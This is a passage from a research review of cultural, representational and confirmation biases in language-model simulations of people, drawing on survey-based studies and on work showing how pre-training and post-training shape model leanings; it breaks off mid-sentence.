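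### Whether the survey creates the tilt

An August 2026 study questions how much these positions mean. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the same ten questions to 12 models and repeated them with different random seeds and wordings. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / (spread between models)

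Noise exceeded the differences between models (a ratio above 1) in 49 of the 117 scorable cases. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by up to 2.4 units on the map. That is more than the average distance that remained between GPT-4o and a country when Tao and colleagues named that country in the prompt.

These results are a good reason to distrust precise positions, such as the claim that one model is more Dutch than another, but a weaker reason to doubt the Western tilt. The ratio compares noise with differences between models. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, those differences would be tiny and the ratio high, no matter how far the models were from Jordan. Nguyen and Ahmad found the tilt again, as all ten models they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half.

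Nguyen and Ahmad disagree with Tao and colleagues mainly about what causes the tilt. If training text causes it, models trained for Arabic or Chinese should sit closer to Arab countries or to China. Nguyen and Ahmad found no such shift. Three Qwen2.5 models, trained on a great deal of Chinese text, stayed firmly on the self-expression side. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, could not be placed because it refused to answer the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the tilt comes less from training text than from the instrument, a ten-question survey in English.

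The Arabic half of this argument is weak, because a model's refusal to answer is not evidence that the model failed to move. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer with the middle of the scale. This put AceGPT near (0.5, 1.5), with no Middle Eastern or North African country close by. They don't treat that position as valid, but it is further towards survival values than any of the ten models they could place. The Chinese half is stronger, but Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, and Qwen2.5-72B's answers about Jordan show that changing only the language can reverse a result.

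Other evidence suggests that the use of ten English questions doesn't explain the whole tilt. GPT-4o gave its orange pumpkin answer in Japanese, and Arif and colleagues asked about presents and manners rather than survey values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) also argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model's skill in a language does not guarantee that it reflects its speakers' values. The tilt looks real, though its exact coordinates are not very reliable. Its cause is less settled and may include post-training, which can also change which side a model takes between rival countries.

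### How evenly accuracy is spread

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, also from August 2026, asks whether models simulate all countries about equally well. It covers 59 countries, 160 questions from the World Values Survey and nine open models. Accuracy is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of answer percentages differ. Unevenness is then

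unevenness = (standard deviation of accuracy across countries) / (average accuracy across countries)

If a model scores 0.8 for one country and 0.6 for another, its average is 0.7, its standard deviation is 0.1 and its unevenness is 0.14. A model that scores 0.5 for both has an unevenness of 0 but is worse for both countries, so unevenness has to be read alongside the average. GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy, 0.739, and an unevenness of 0.049. ChatGLM3-6B was less accurate but had the lowest unevenness, 0.029.

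Models were generally more accurate about countries with higher incomes, more internet use and more individualistic cultures. This could be because there is less text from other countries or because the models treat Western norms as the default. Correlations with national wealth cannot distinguish these explanations, because richer and better-connected populations write more of the web and many of them are Western.

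The researchers also added to the prompt a summary of how the same group of people had answered three related questions. With one way of choosing those questions, GLM-4-9B's unevenness fell from 0.049 to 0.026. Much of the gap evidently arose because the model lacked local information, or had it but didn't use it. This remedy requires real survey answers from the population, which many simulation designers don't have.

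Asking models questions in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually raised accuracy for people who speak those languages. But only four of the eight models tested this way spread the gains fairly evenly. In the other four, the gains went mainly to certain language groups, so the bias shifted in favour of those groups. Fine-tuning can similarly shift error from one country to another.

### One assumption for a whole country

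A model can avoid foreign norms and still treat a country's people as all the same. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, September 2026) tested this with the European Social Survey. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 questions while playing 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real country averages, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

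With only a persona's sex, age and birth year, Qwen's typical correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. Adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent improvement. When Wang gave respondents the wrong country and left the rest of their profiles unchanged, the typical correlation with their real country fell to 0.34 on the questions whose scales ran in the usual direction. This was lower than the 0.40 with no country named, so the country label was clearly affecting the model's answers.

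Within each country, the model's answers barely reflected the differences between individuals. The typical correlation between a simulated respondent's answers and the real person's was at most 0.028, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary statistical model that used five demographic traits. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries also estimated a country's average answer better than the language model did on 41 of the 42 questions.

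Wang calls this a country-level assumption. It is a different fault from the orange pumpkin because the model may be applying ideas about Finland to Finns. Those ideas could come from survey results or national stereotypes, and Wang's experiment cannot separate the two. The experiment also used English prompts and two small models. Larger models may make better use of personal details.

One of Wang's results suggests that what looks like cultural bias in survey answers may come from a misread answer scale. On whether same-sex couples should be able to adopt, the simulation ranked countries almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.73. The answer scale, on which 1 meant strong agreement, is a more likely cause than a serious misunderstanding of European attitudes. The prompt gave only the numbers, and the model seems to have treated higher numbers as more favourable. When Wang labelled both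 ends of the scale in words, giving the model the country's name no longer made the rankings worse on questions of this type.

### Whether a country is a culture

Nearly all of this evidence uses country as a proxy for culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality to stand for culture. They object that nations are political units whose people do not share a single culture, and that people create and change their culture as they interact.

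A model can have a wrong default within a country, and a comparison with the national average could easily miss it. Madhusudan and colleagues asked people from five regions of India about everyday customs. On 132 questions, every region had a clear answer, but all five gave the same answer on only 52 of them, or 39%. The true figure may be higher, because the study had just five participants per region and counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. When the researchers named no region, the models chose answers from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than they would have if their choices had been spread evenly across the regions.

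A model can also score well for a country while flattening the differences among its people, since most studies compare only group averages, as *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) notes. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) adds that how researchers group people into cultures affects the pattern of agreement they find in a model.

One reply is that countries differ a great deal. In the 59-country study, the average difference between countries' answers was 0.478 on the Jensen–Shannon scale, compared with 0.214 between the sexes and at most 0.288 between groups defined by age, education or income. This justifies including the country in a persona, though it doesn't show that people within a country agree with each other.

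*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested nationality against other traits more directly by comparing ten commercial models, given no personas, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the models agreed with that person as 15 social traits combined, including education, income and religion. Country and social traits together explained substantially more than either alone, so nationality is a useful but incomplete guide to whose values the models' answers reflect.

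Zhou and colleagues argue that when researchers collect statements such as "in this group, people believe that", they mostly learn stereotypes, because the statements record what people say about a group. Better sampling of regions and classes would not solve this problem. It is serious for lists of norms, including the country profiles that Arif and colleagues used, but less so for surveys and records of behaviour, which at least measure what members of the group say or do themselves.

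Cultural bias can be defined for any target population, not just a nation. The definition requires evidence of that population's norms, and errors that lean towards another group's norms. For example, a designer simulating a neighbourhood in Chennai needs answers from people in that part of South India. A close match with the Indian average would be poor evidence that the simulated neighbours behave like the real ones.

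## Confirmation bias: how beliefs steer the search for and weighing of evidence

Survey answers record what simulated people believe at one moment. A simulation of a rumour or a political movement also depends on how those people look for evidence and how they respond to evidence others show them.

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the psychological research and described the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". People usually do this unwittingly and, unlike a defence lawyer who knowingly presents one side of a case, may sincerely believe they are being fair. They treat evidence selectively to protect beliefs they care about, which Nickerson calls the motivated form, but they do something similar when they have no stake in the answer, such as when testing a guess about a row of numbers.

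### Searching for evidence

The number experiment is the older of the two classic demonstrations. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, along with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

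One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted the rule, so she announced that it was to add two each time. Because every set she tried followed her own guess, she could not have learned from them that the true rule was broader. A set that broke her guess, such as 1-17-23, would have shown her this at once.

Wason counted how many of each student's sets were incompatible with the reasons the student had given, and how many were compatible:

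ratio = (incompatible sets) / (compatible sets)

The six students who got the rule right on their first announcement had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the 22 who got it wrong. The successful students also tested more sets before announcing, averaging eight, while the others averaged fewer than four.

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that testing cases that fit one's guess is not necessarily a bias. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that such a test can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower.

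| Guess | True rule | Testing a set that fits the guess | Testing a set that breaks the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two each time | Any increasing numbers (broader) | 8-10-12 fits the rule, as every such set will, so the guess survives | 1-17-23 fits the rule, so the guess is wrong |
| Any increasing numbers | Consecutive even numbers (narrower) | 1-2-3 doesn't fit the rule, so the guess is wrong | 3-2-1 doesn't fit the rule, as no such set will, so the guess survives |

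Wason's students used a strategy that works well in the second row but badly in the first, where his task belongs. Outside the laboratory, too, whether a search is biased depends on what the source could show as well as on what the searcher hopes to find. Suppose a voter who thinks a councillor is honest reads the councillor's expense claims. She may expect them to support her view, but they could also show that she is wrong.

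### Interpreting and remembering it

The other classic experiment tested how people weigh evidence they didn't choose. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and both reported holding their original view more strongly afterwards.

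Nickerson describes a similar result from a videotape of a child taking a school test. Viewers who thought the child came from a well-off family rated her performance above her grade level, while those who thought she came from a poor one rated the same performance below it.

Confirmation bias can also affect memory. FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, an entry in a glossary of research terms, lists recall alongside seeking and interpreting evidence. In one experiment that Nickerson reviews, participants remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. Language-model agents could show the same bias when their only memory is a summary that the model writes, as in one of Chuang and colleagues' designs. Even if an agent responded fairly to every message, its summary might still be one-sided.

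Confirmation bias can therefore affect who hears from whom, as well as how an agent updates its opinion. Selective search can appear only where agents choose their contacts or their reading. Chuang and colleagues paired agents at random, which ruled out selective search in their simulation no matter how biased the model was.

### When a strong belief looks like a bias

Someone who hardly moves after seeing contrary evidence may be weighing it correctly. The standard rule for revising a belief is Bayes' theorem, which in its simplest form is

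new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a disappointing trial result is four times as likely if a drug doesn't work as if it does. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the drug works is then 1/4. A doctor who was 50% sure that the drug works (odds of 1 to 1) should now be 20% sure. A doctor who was 99% sure (99 to 1) should now be about 96% sure. The second doctor has barely changed her mind, even though both gave the trial the same weight.

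A strong belief is harder to distinguish from a bias when people also judge the source of the evidence. If a hundred earlier trials found that the drug works, it is reasonable to suspect a mistake in the one that disagrees and discount it. To an observer, this looks much like how the readers treated the death-penalty studies.

Some behaviour rules out the innocent explanation. Nickerson reports experiments in which people guessed the mix of coloured beads in a bag after seeing a few of them. Drawing a particular colour could make people more confident in their guess even when that colour was equally likely whether the guess was right or wrong. Such a draw has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed anyone's confidence, however sure they were beforehand.

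### An updating rule with unequal weights

The simple updating rule from older opinion models can show what biased weighing does to a group. With opinions from −1 to +1, a message m and a weight w, the rule is

o (new) = o + w × (m − o)

The weight w is 0.4 if the message is on the agent's side of zero and 0.1 if it is on the other side. One agent starts at +0.5 and another at −0.5, and both hear a message at +1 and then one at −1.

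- The first agent agrees with the first message and moves to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.70. It disagrees with the second and moves only to 0.70 − 0.1 × 1.70 = +0.53.
- The second agent disagrees with the first message and moves to −0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = −0.35. It agrees with the second and moves to −0.35 − 0.4 × 0.65 = −0.61.

The same two messages have pushed the agents further apart. If every message had a weight of 0.25, the agents would have moved to about +0.22 and −0.34, and the gap between them would have almost halved.

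| Agents | Weight if the message agrees | Weight if it disagrees | First agent ends at | Second agent ends at | Gap (1.00 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.53 | −0.61 | 1.14 |
| Even-handed | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.22 | −0.34 | 0.56 |
| Stubborn | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.90 |

The stubborn agents are included because people easily confuse stubbornness with bias. They resist contrary messages even more than the biased agents do, but they resist messages that agree with them just as much, so their opinions slowly converge. An experiment that shows agents only contrary messages cannot distinguish stubbornness from bias.

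The difference grows if the pair of messages keeps repeating. When beliefs are measured after each message at −1, both even-handed agents settle at about −0.14. The biased agents settle at about +0.57 and −0.74, even though they hear the same messages.

Selective search can produce the same apparent stubbornness even when an agent weighs all messages equally. If the first agent gives every message a weight of 0.25 but skips the one at −1 and hears the one at +1 twice, it ends at about +0.72. We can't tell from its final opinion whether it discounted the opposing message or never heard it, but we could tell from a log of the messages it received.

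### Whose bias it is

Confirmation bias in a simulation may come from the person being simulated, the model or the researcher. The simulation should include only the simulated person's bias, and only at the strength found in the target population.

A model's own tendencies could also distort the confirmation bias of the personas it simulates, even if the agents' average amount of bias is right. A model that rarely revises its first answer might make every persona equally dogmatic, including people who have barely thought about the issue. One that revises too readily, perhaps because it was post-trained to agree with whoever is speaking, might turn lifelong partisans into open-minded listeners.

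Measuring a model's confirmation bias requires a test in which the model has to deal with evidence, and a test's label does not always match what it measures. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a category for biases in how models evaluate evidence, and cites both Nickerson and the death-penalty experiment for it. But it measures these biases with ambiguous stories about people from different social groups, to which the right answer is "Cannot be determined". Three models gave that answer between 83% and 91% of the time. This is a useful measure of stereotyping, but it does not show whether a model would accept a study that contradicted its position.

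Researchers can introduce the bias by writing it into the prompt, or by accepting only the results they expected. A researcher who believes that social media polarises people might suspect a faulty prompt and rewrite it when her agents reach agreement, but stop and write up the result when they polarise. Each rewrite may be sensible, but she is doing what Wason's students did, because she never looks for faults in the runs that fit her guess. The questions researchers ask the agents can have a similar effect. Nickerson describes interviewers who had to find out whether somebody was an extrovert and sometimes asked questions that extroverts and introverts would answer in much the same way. Almost any reply then seemed to support the interviewer's idea.

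### Language models on Wason's task

Jhaveri and colleagues tested language models' own confirmation bias by giving them a version of Wason's task. They tested eight models, but report eleven because they ran three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

Each game began with three numbers that fitted four different rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both positive and negative numbers, and contain a multiple of 3. One of the four was the hidden rule. The model stated a guess, tested a new set of numbers, learned whether it fitted, and repeated this for 45 turns. Each model played 80 games. Another model turned every guess into a short computer program, which checked whether the next test fitted the guess or broke it. Jhaveri and colleagues then calculated

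ratio = (tests that broke the current guess) / (tests that fitted it)

counting only the turns before the model first guessed correctly.

With Wason's original instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly tested sets that fitted its guess. These ratios aren't directly comparable with the students' 1.79 and 0.24, because Wason checked each reason against all the sets that came after it, not just the next one, and averaged the results over students.

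Two prompts borrowed from research on people reduced the imbalance. One told the model to pick a feature of the last set and try its opposite. The other asked it to find two rules, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that didn't. In the six set-ups with reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. In the five without reasoning, it was 19% at first, 25% with the first prompt and 13% with the second.

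In one study that Nickerson reviews, people likewise rarely offered arguments against their own position unprompted, though they could produce them when a researcher asked.

Reasoning itself did not reduce the bias. The three Qwen3 models were run both with and without reasoning, and with it they solved more games but tested their guesses in a more one-sided way.

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
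|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A designer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is also more even-handed, or that a model with a low ratio reasons badly. Across all the set-ups, higher ratios went with higher success, but the Qwen3 results show that success can rise for other reasons, such as better guesses.

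Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to part of this experiment. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were generally broad, but a few were narrow, including "all end with 1" and "all cube numbers". If the hidden rule is "all end with 1" and the model guesses "descending", testing 9-6-3 refutes the guess. The ratio still counts that test as confirmatory, so some of the measured bias may have been sound testing.

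Jhaveri and colleagues also checked whether models did well simply because they already favoured the right rules. They gave the Qwen3 models, in reasoning mode, a list of the candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. Higher ratios were still associated with more success. The ratios were also far higher than before, between 0.55 and 1.00 even without the helpful prompts. The games were much shorter, so the comparison is rough, but the increase fits Nickerson's view that people often fail to test a belief because they are considering only one possibility. Adding the opposites prompt raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79%.

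The experiment is good evidence that these models search selectively when they test their own guesses. It is only indirect evidence about simulated people, because the models had no persona and nothing at stake, and they chose their evidence rather than reading evidence someone else sent them. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a model's belief, because when the researchers repeatedly sampled one model's guess from the same point in a game, the new guess matched the original about 82% of the time.

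Jhaveri and colleagues treat the bias as a fault to remove, which makes sense for an agent that does scientific research. They trained Qwen3-32B on answers it had produced with the opposites prompt, and its success rate without the prompt rose from 41% to 64%. This training could also make the model worse at playing a committed partisan, but the experiment did not test role-play.

### A simulation that told its agents to be biased

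Researchers can prompt agents to show confirmation bias. In a simulation of fake news published in 2024, Liu and colleagues told the agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". Zhou, Huang and colleagues repeated the simulation with and without that instruction in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025).

The repeat was part of a wider review of how researchers design such simulations. PIMMUR stands for six conditions that Zhou and colleagues think a credible simulation should meet:

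- agents have distinct profiles;
- they interact with each other;
- they have memories;
- the prompts don't steer them towards a result;
- they can't tell what the experiment is about;
- researchers compare the outcome with data on real people.

Of the 32 studies they could assess, only four met all six.

In the fake-news simulation, 30 agents played by GPT-3.5 talked for 20 rounds, and two of them started with false stories. In each round, every agent exchanged views with three others, thought about what it had heard and decided whether to believe the story. With the original instruction, 56.1% of the agents believed the fake news, compared with 32.8% without that instruction.

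Zhou and colleagues' introduction describes the 56.1% as the share of agents that exhibited confirmation bias, but the experiment counted agents that believed the story. *Belief in False Information* (2026), a research review, reports that confirmation bias in people is positively correlated with believing false information, so belief is at best an indirect sign of the bias.

In this simulation, a larger share of believers may not even indicate stronger confirmation bias. The instruction told agents to be more sceptical of anything that contradicted their existing beliefs. In the updating rule above, the agent at −0.5 that heard a message at +1 moved to −0.35 with biased weights and to about −0.13 with equal ones, so the bias weakened the effect of a message it disagreed with. Agents that initially doubted a fake story and followed the instruction should therefore have been harder to convince,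 but overall the instruction increased the share of believers. Perhaps the stories suited what most of the agents already believed, or perhaps the model interpreted the instruction as a hint to be gullible. The share of believers doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The drop of 23 percentage points shows the effect of a leading prompt, not what happens when agents can't recognise an experiment. Recognition is a real concern, because GPT-4o and Qwen-3 correctly identified the purpose of 53.1% of the studies from the instructions alone. But Zhou and colleagues judged that the original fake-news simulation did not have this problem, and in the repeat they compared prompts that differed in the instruction about bias. A large part of the original finding therefore came from the researchers' own instruction.

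The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that 32.8% is the realistic figure. Real people might be closer to either number or to neither. Many agents without the instruction said they needed more information before they could believe the story, which sounds more like a careful assistant than a typical reader of rumours. When the story contradicted natural science, such as a claim that hurricanes had been known to cross the equator, nearly every run ended within five rounds with no believers. This probably reflects the model's knowledge of hurricanes more than its handling of evidence.

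Writing confirmation bias into a prompt can still be legitimate if real members of the target population discount contrary evidence and the model doesn't. The bias is then an assumption, like a weight chosen for an equation, so the designer can report what follows from it but can't present the bias itself as a finding. An instruction in words is also harder to set than a weight, since a phrase like "a similar tendency" could produce far more or far less bias than people have. To set it, the designer would need to know how much real people from that population change their views after reading the same messages.

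## Where each bias enters: training text, later training and prompts

Critics usually trace the biases of simulated people back to the internet. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some people wrote far more of the training text than others.
2. A model reproduces the frequencies in that text.
3. Simulated people therefore inherit its skew.

The conclusion doesn't follow directly from the premises. In the earlier example, 30% of rural people support a policy, but city people wrote 90% of the text about it. If a model reproduced the frequencies in that text exactly and could tell who had written what, 30% of its rural personas would support the policy, which is correct. Only agents with no persona would inherit the skew towards city views. For the rural personas to be inaccurate, the model would have to learn badly from the scarce rural text or fill the gap with other people's text, and either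 would make the second premise partly false. The argument also assumes that nothing after pre-training changes what the model has learned.

### What the training text contains

The first premise is well supported for language and place. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. Its multilingual counterpart has 2.7 trillion English tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 600,000 Javanese ones.

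The language of a text also affects which places it describes. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that English image captions mention the United States, Britain and Canada too often and African and South American countries too rarely, while Japanese captions mention Japan most. This evidence is from captions rather than articles, but many of the captions came from the same web crawls that supply text for language models.

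Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in the training data that Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). The ratios were between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in four pre-training collections, and about 6.3 and 4.5 to 1 in two post-training collections, although a smaller share of the post-training documents was political.

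These counts matter for representation and cultural bias but have little to do with confirmation bias, because a collection of text could represent every group in exact proportion and still consist entirely of one-sided arguments.

### Tracing food and clothing to the training text

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested the second premise on OLMo-7B, a small base model whose training text anyone can search. The model completed sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. A second model then picked out the foods and garments from the completions.

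To decide whether OLMo-7B had memorised a link between, say, biryani and India, Li and colleagues searched the training text for documents that mention both. They kept a document if it mentioned India at least as often as all other cultures combined, and if the two terms were close enough for the model to read them together. They also kept documents that mentioned India at least half as often as the others, provided the terms were within two sentences of each other. They then calculated

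contribution score = (documents kept) / (all documents that mention biryani)

and compared India's score with those of all the cultures for which the model had produced biryani:

z = (India's score − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

A z-score of 2.6 or more counts as a memorised association. Suppose a dish appears in 10,000 documents and the model names it for 21 cultures. If 3,000 documents link it to India and 100 link it to each of the other 20 cultures, India scores 0.30 and the others score 0.01. India's z-score is then about 4.5, so the dish counts as memorised for India alone. Chicken, with similar scores for every culture, would not count as memorised for any of them.

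The rule can't identify an item as memorised if the model produced it for six or seven cultures. One score among n can't be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, so with six or seven scores none can reach 2.6, whatever the documents contain. Li and colleagues' separate rule covers only items produced for five cultures or fewer, so they may have slightly undercounted memorised items.

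The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. When the model lacked memorised items, it gave generic ones or items from better-documented cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans. Generic items, such as chicken and T-shirts, were those it produced for at least half of all cultures. They appeared in 79% of its food answers and 91% of its clothing answers.

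The second premise is therefore too simple. When text about a culture was scarce, OLMo-7B substituted common or foreign foods and clothes, so each culture's share of the answers was not proportional to the number of documents about it. The generic answers look more like representation bias and the kimonos more like cultural bias, so the same shortage of text may produce both.

Memorised items are not necessarily accurate, though. Li and colleagues consider them highly desirable because they are specific to a culture, but many people in Japan wear T-shirts, and a simulation that put them all in kimonos would be less realistic. The study shows where associations come from but doesn't measure how well they match what people eat and wear. It also relies on correlations in one model.

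### Setting the frequencies on purpose

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues directly controlled how often different answers appeared in the training data, though in post-training rather than pre-training. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

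They trained three base models on these sets by five routes, which combined three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, it produces several answers and learns from the rewards they receive. The outcome was

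agreement = (answers that match the first group) / (answers that match either group)

After training on a 70:30 mixture, a model that reproduced those frequencies would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, all five routes instead gave the larger group more than its share. This excess was smallest for routes that ended in GRPO. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture.

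The exaggeration persisted when Liu and colleagues used the models' full answer probabilities, so it isn't explained by always choosing the most likely answer, which would turn a 70:30 split into 100:0. This is a little surprising for supervised fine-tuning, since its training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mix of answers in the training data.

The order of training also mattered. When a model already had a preference, further supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed it, whereas DPO on such a mixture left it almost unchanged. The contents of the last training set alone were therefore not enough to predict which group a model would favour.

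### How later training narrows the answers

Flattening is the clearest case of a distortion that simulated people don't simply inherit from the web. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, through three stages of post-training. At each stage the model played respondents to the World Values Survey from 12 countries, and Ziaei calculated

spread retained = (standard deviation of simulated answers) / (standard deviation of real answers)

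The base model scored 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's did. Some of that variety was probably noise, because the base model's average error was larger than the later versions'. Supervised fine-tuning cut the score to 0.59 while raising accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The later stages barely changed the score.

Ziaei then fine-tuned a post-trained version on real survey answers, a remedy many designers might try. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread fell to 0.50. The spread was 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the rich Western democracies in the sample. The training examples came from all 12 countries, so a lack of survey data about Nigeria does not obviously explain the gap. Post-training can therefore flatten groups and also portray them unevenly. However, the test had only six questions, and a smaller Qwen model showed little difference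 between countries at any stage.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same narrowing in every model family they could compare. More pre-training on ordinary text didn't widen the gap between a base model and its post-trained version, which suggests that the gap comes from instruction training rather than from more training of any kind. They report that the gap grew at each stage of post-training, while Ziaei found that nearly all the loss came at the first stage.

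The model can still describe the variety it fails to produce, so the loss seems to occur when it answers as a person. When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution of answers in a single request, the error was less than half of what it was when they added up the answers of many personas.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in three pairs of base and post-trained models, using 59 questions about economics. The base models were better at playing individual Americans, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimating what percentage of a group would give each answer. The base models shrank the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Post-training may therefore partly explain the exaggerated links between race and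 musical taste in Ma and colleagues' simulation, though nobody has run that simulation on base models.

One conjecture is that a post-trained model asked to play a Republican plays an assistant playing a Republican, so the same assistant character affects every persona. A simpler explanation, which Grief-Albert and colleagues point out is also possible, is that post-training just makes outputs less random. Base models are better simulators than post-trained ones, but not necessarily good ones. On one of the two error measures, they beat a guess that made every answer equally likely in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

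Whether a base model or an instruction-trained model is more accurate also depends on the question. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models tend to do better where people disagree, while instruction-trained models do better where people mostly agree. A designer who tests models on uncontroversial questions could easily pick the wrong kind for simulating a political argument.

### Which country the model favours

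*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, May 2026) is the most direct challenge to the inheritance argument for cultural bias. It compared seven base models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, with their post-trained versions. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft for entering its airspace, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The disputes covered 28 country pairs. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and also asked which side had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of choosing the first country or the letter A would cancel out.

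They measured the preference in log-odds. If a model gives China's side a probability p, then

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Zero means no preference, and positive values favour China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 (about 46% for China) as a base model to +2.91 (about 95%) after post-training. The scale is symmetrical, so a score of −2.91 would mean about 5% for China.

Telling Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it. The model even favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, over another invented country, Bretherland.

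Across the seven developers, the pattern is weaker. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, while the fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved against it. Seven coin tosses would split at least this unevenly one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China, and the other three Chinese models were close to neutral or slightly against. One of those three, GLM 4, had a base version that started at −1.47, but Bladon and Bent set that version aside because its training may already have included instruction data.

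Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model that appears neutral may still have a preference that their multiple-choice test fails to bring out. In that case, post-training would have made an existing bias visible rather than created it. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so larger ones may behave differently. The paper's title overstates the result, since post-training uses data too. The experiment can't show which part of post-training caused the change or whether anyone intended it.

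Taking China's side in a dispute also differs from applying Chinese norms to people who don't share them. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey test, the Qwen2.5 models' answers stayed firmly on the self-expression side of the cultural map, so a model can apparently favour a country without reflecting its values. The finding counts against the claim that web text explains every national leaning, but it doesn't explain the Western tilt, whose measurement is disputed.

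Other evidence suggests that models inherit political positions from their training text. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions in training documents with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. For the one model family they could follow through post-training, the correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model. But the pre-training collections also had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. A model's positions would therefore match collections it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training text, which makes the 0.88 weaker evidence of inheritance.

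The two results can both be right. Pre-training may set a model's leaning on issues such as welfare, where the training text leans one way, while post-training may determine which of two rival countries it favors when the text is more balanced. Testing this conjecture would require running both tests on the same models at every stage of training.

### Knowledge that safety training holds back

Post-training can also stop a model from stating a norm it has learned. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa answer survey questions. Twenty-nine of the questions were on topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. When a model refused to answer one of these, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned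 to the possible answers just before refusing.

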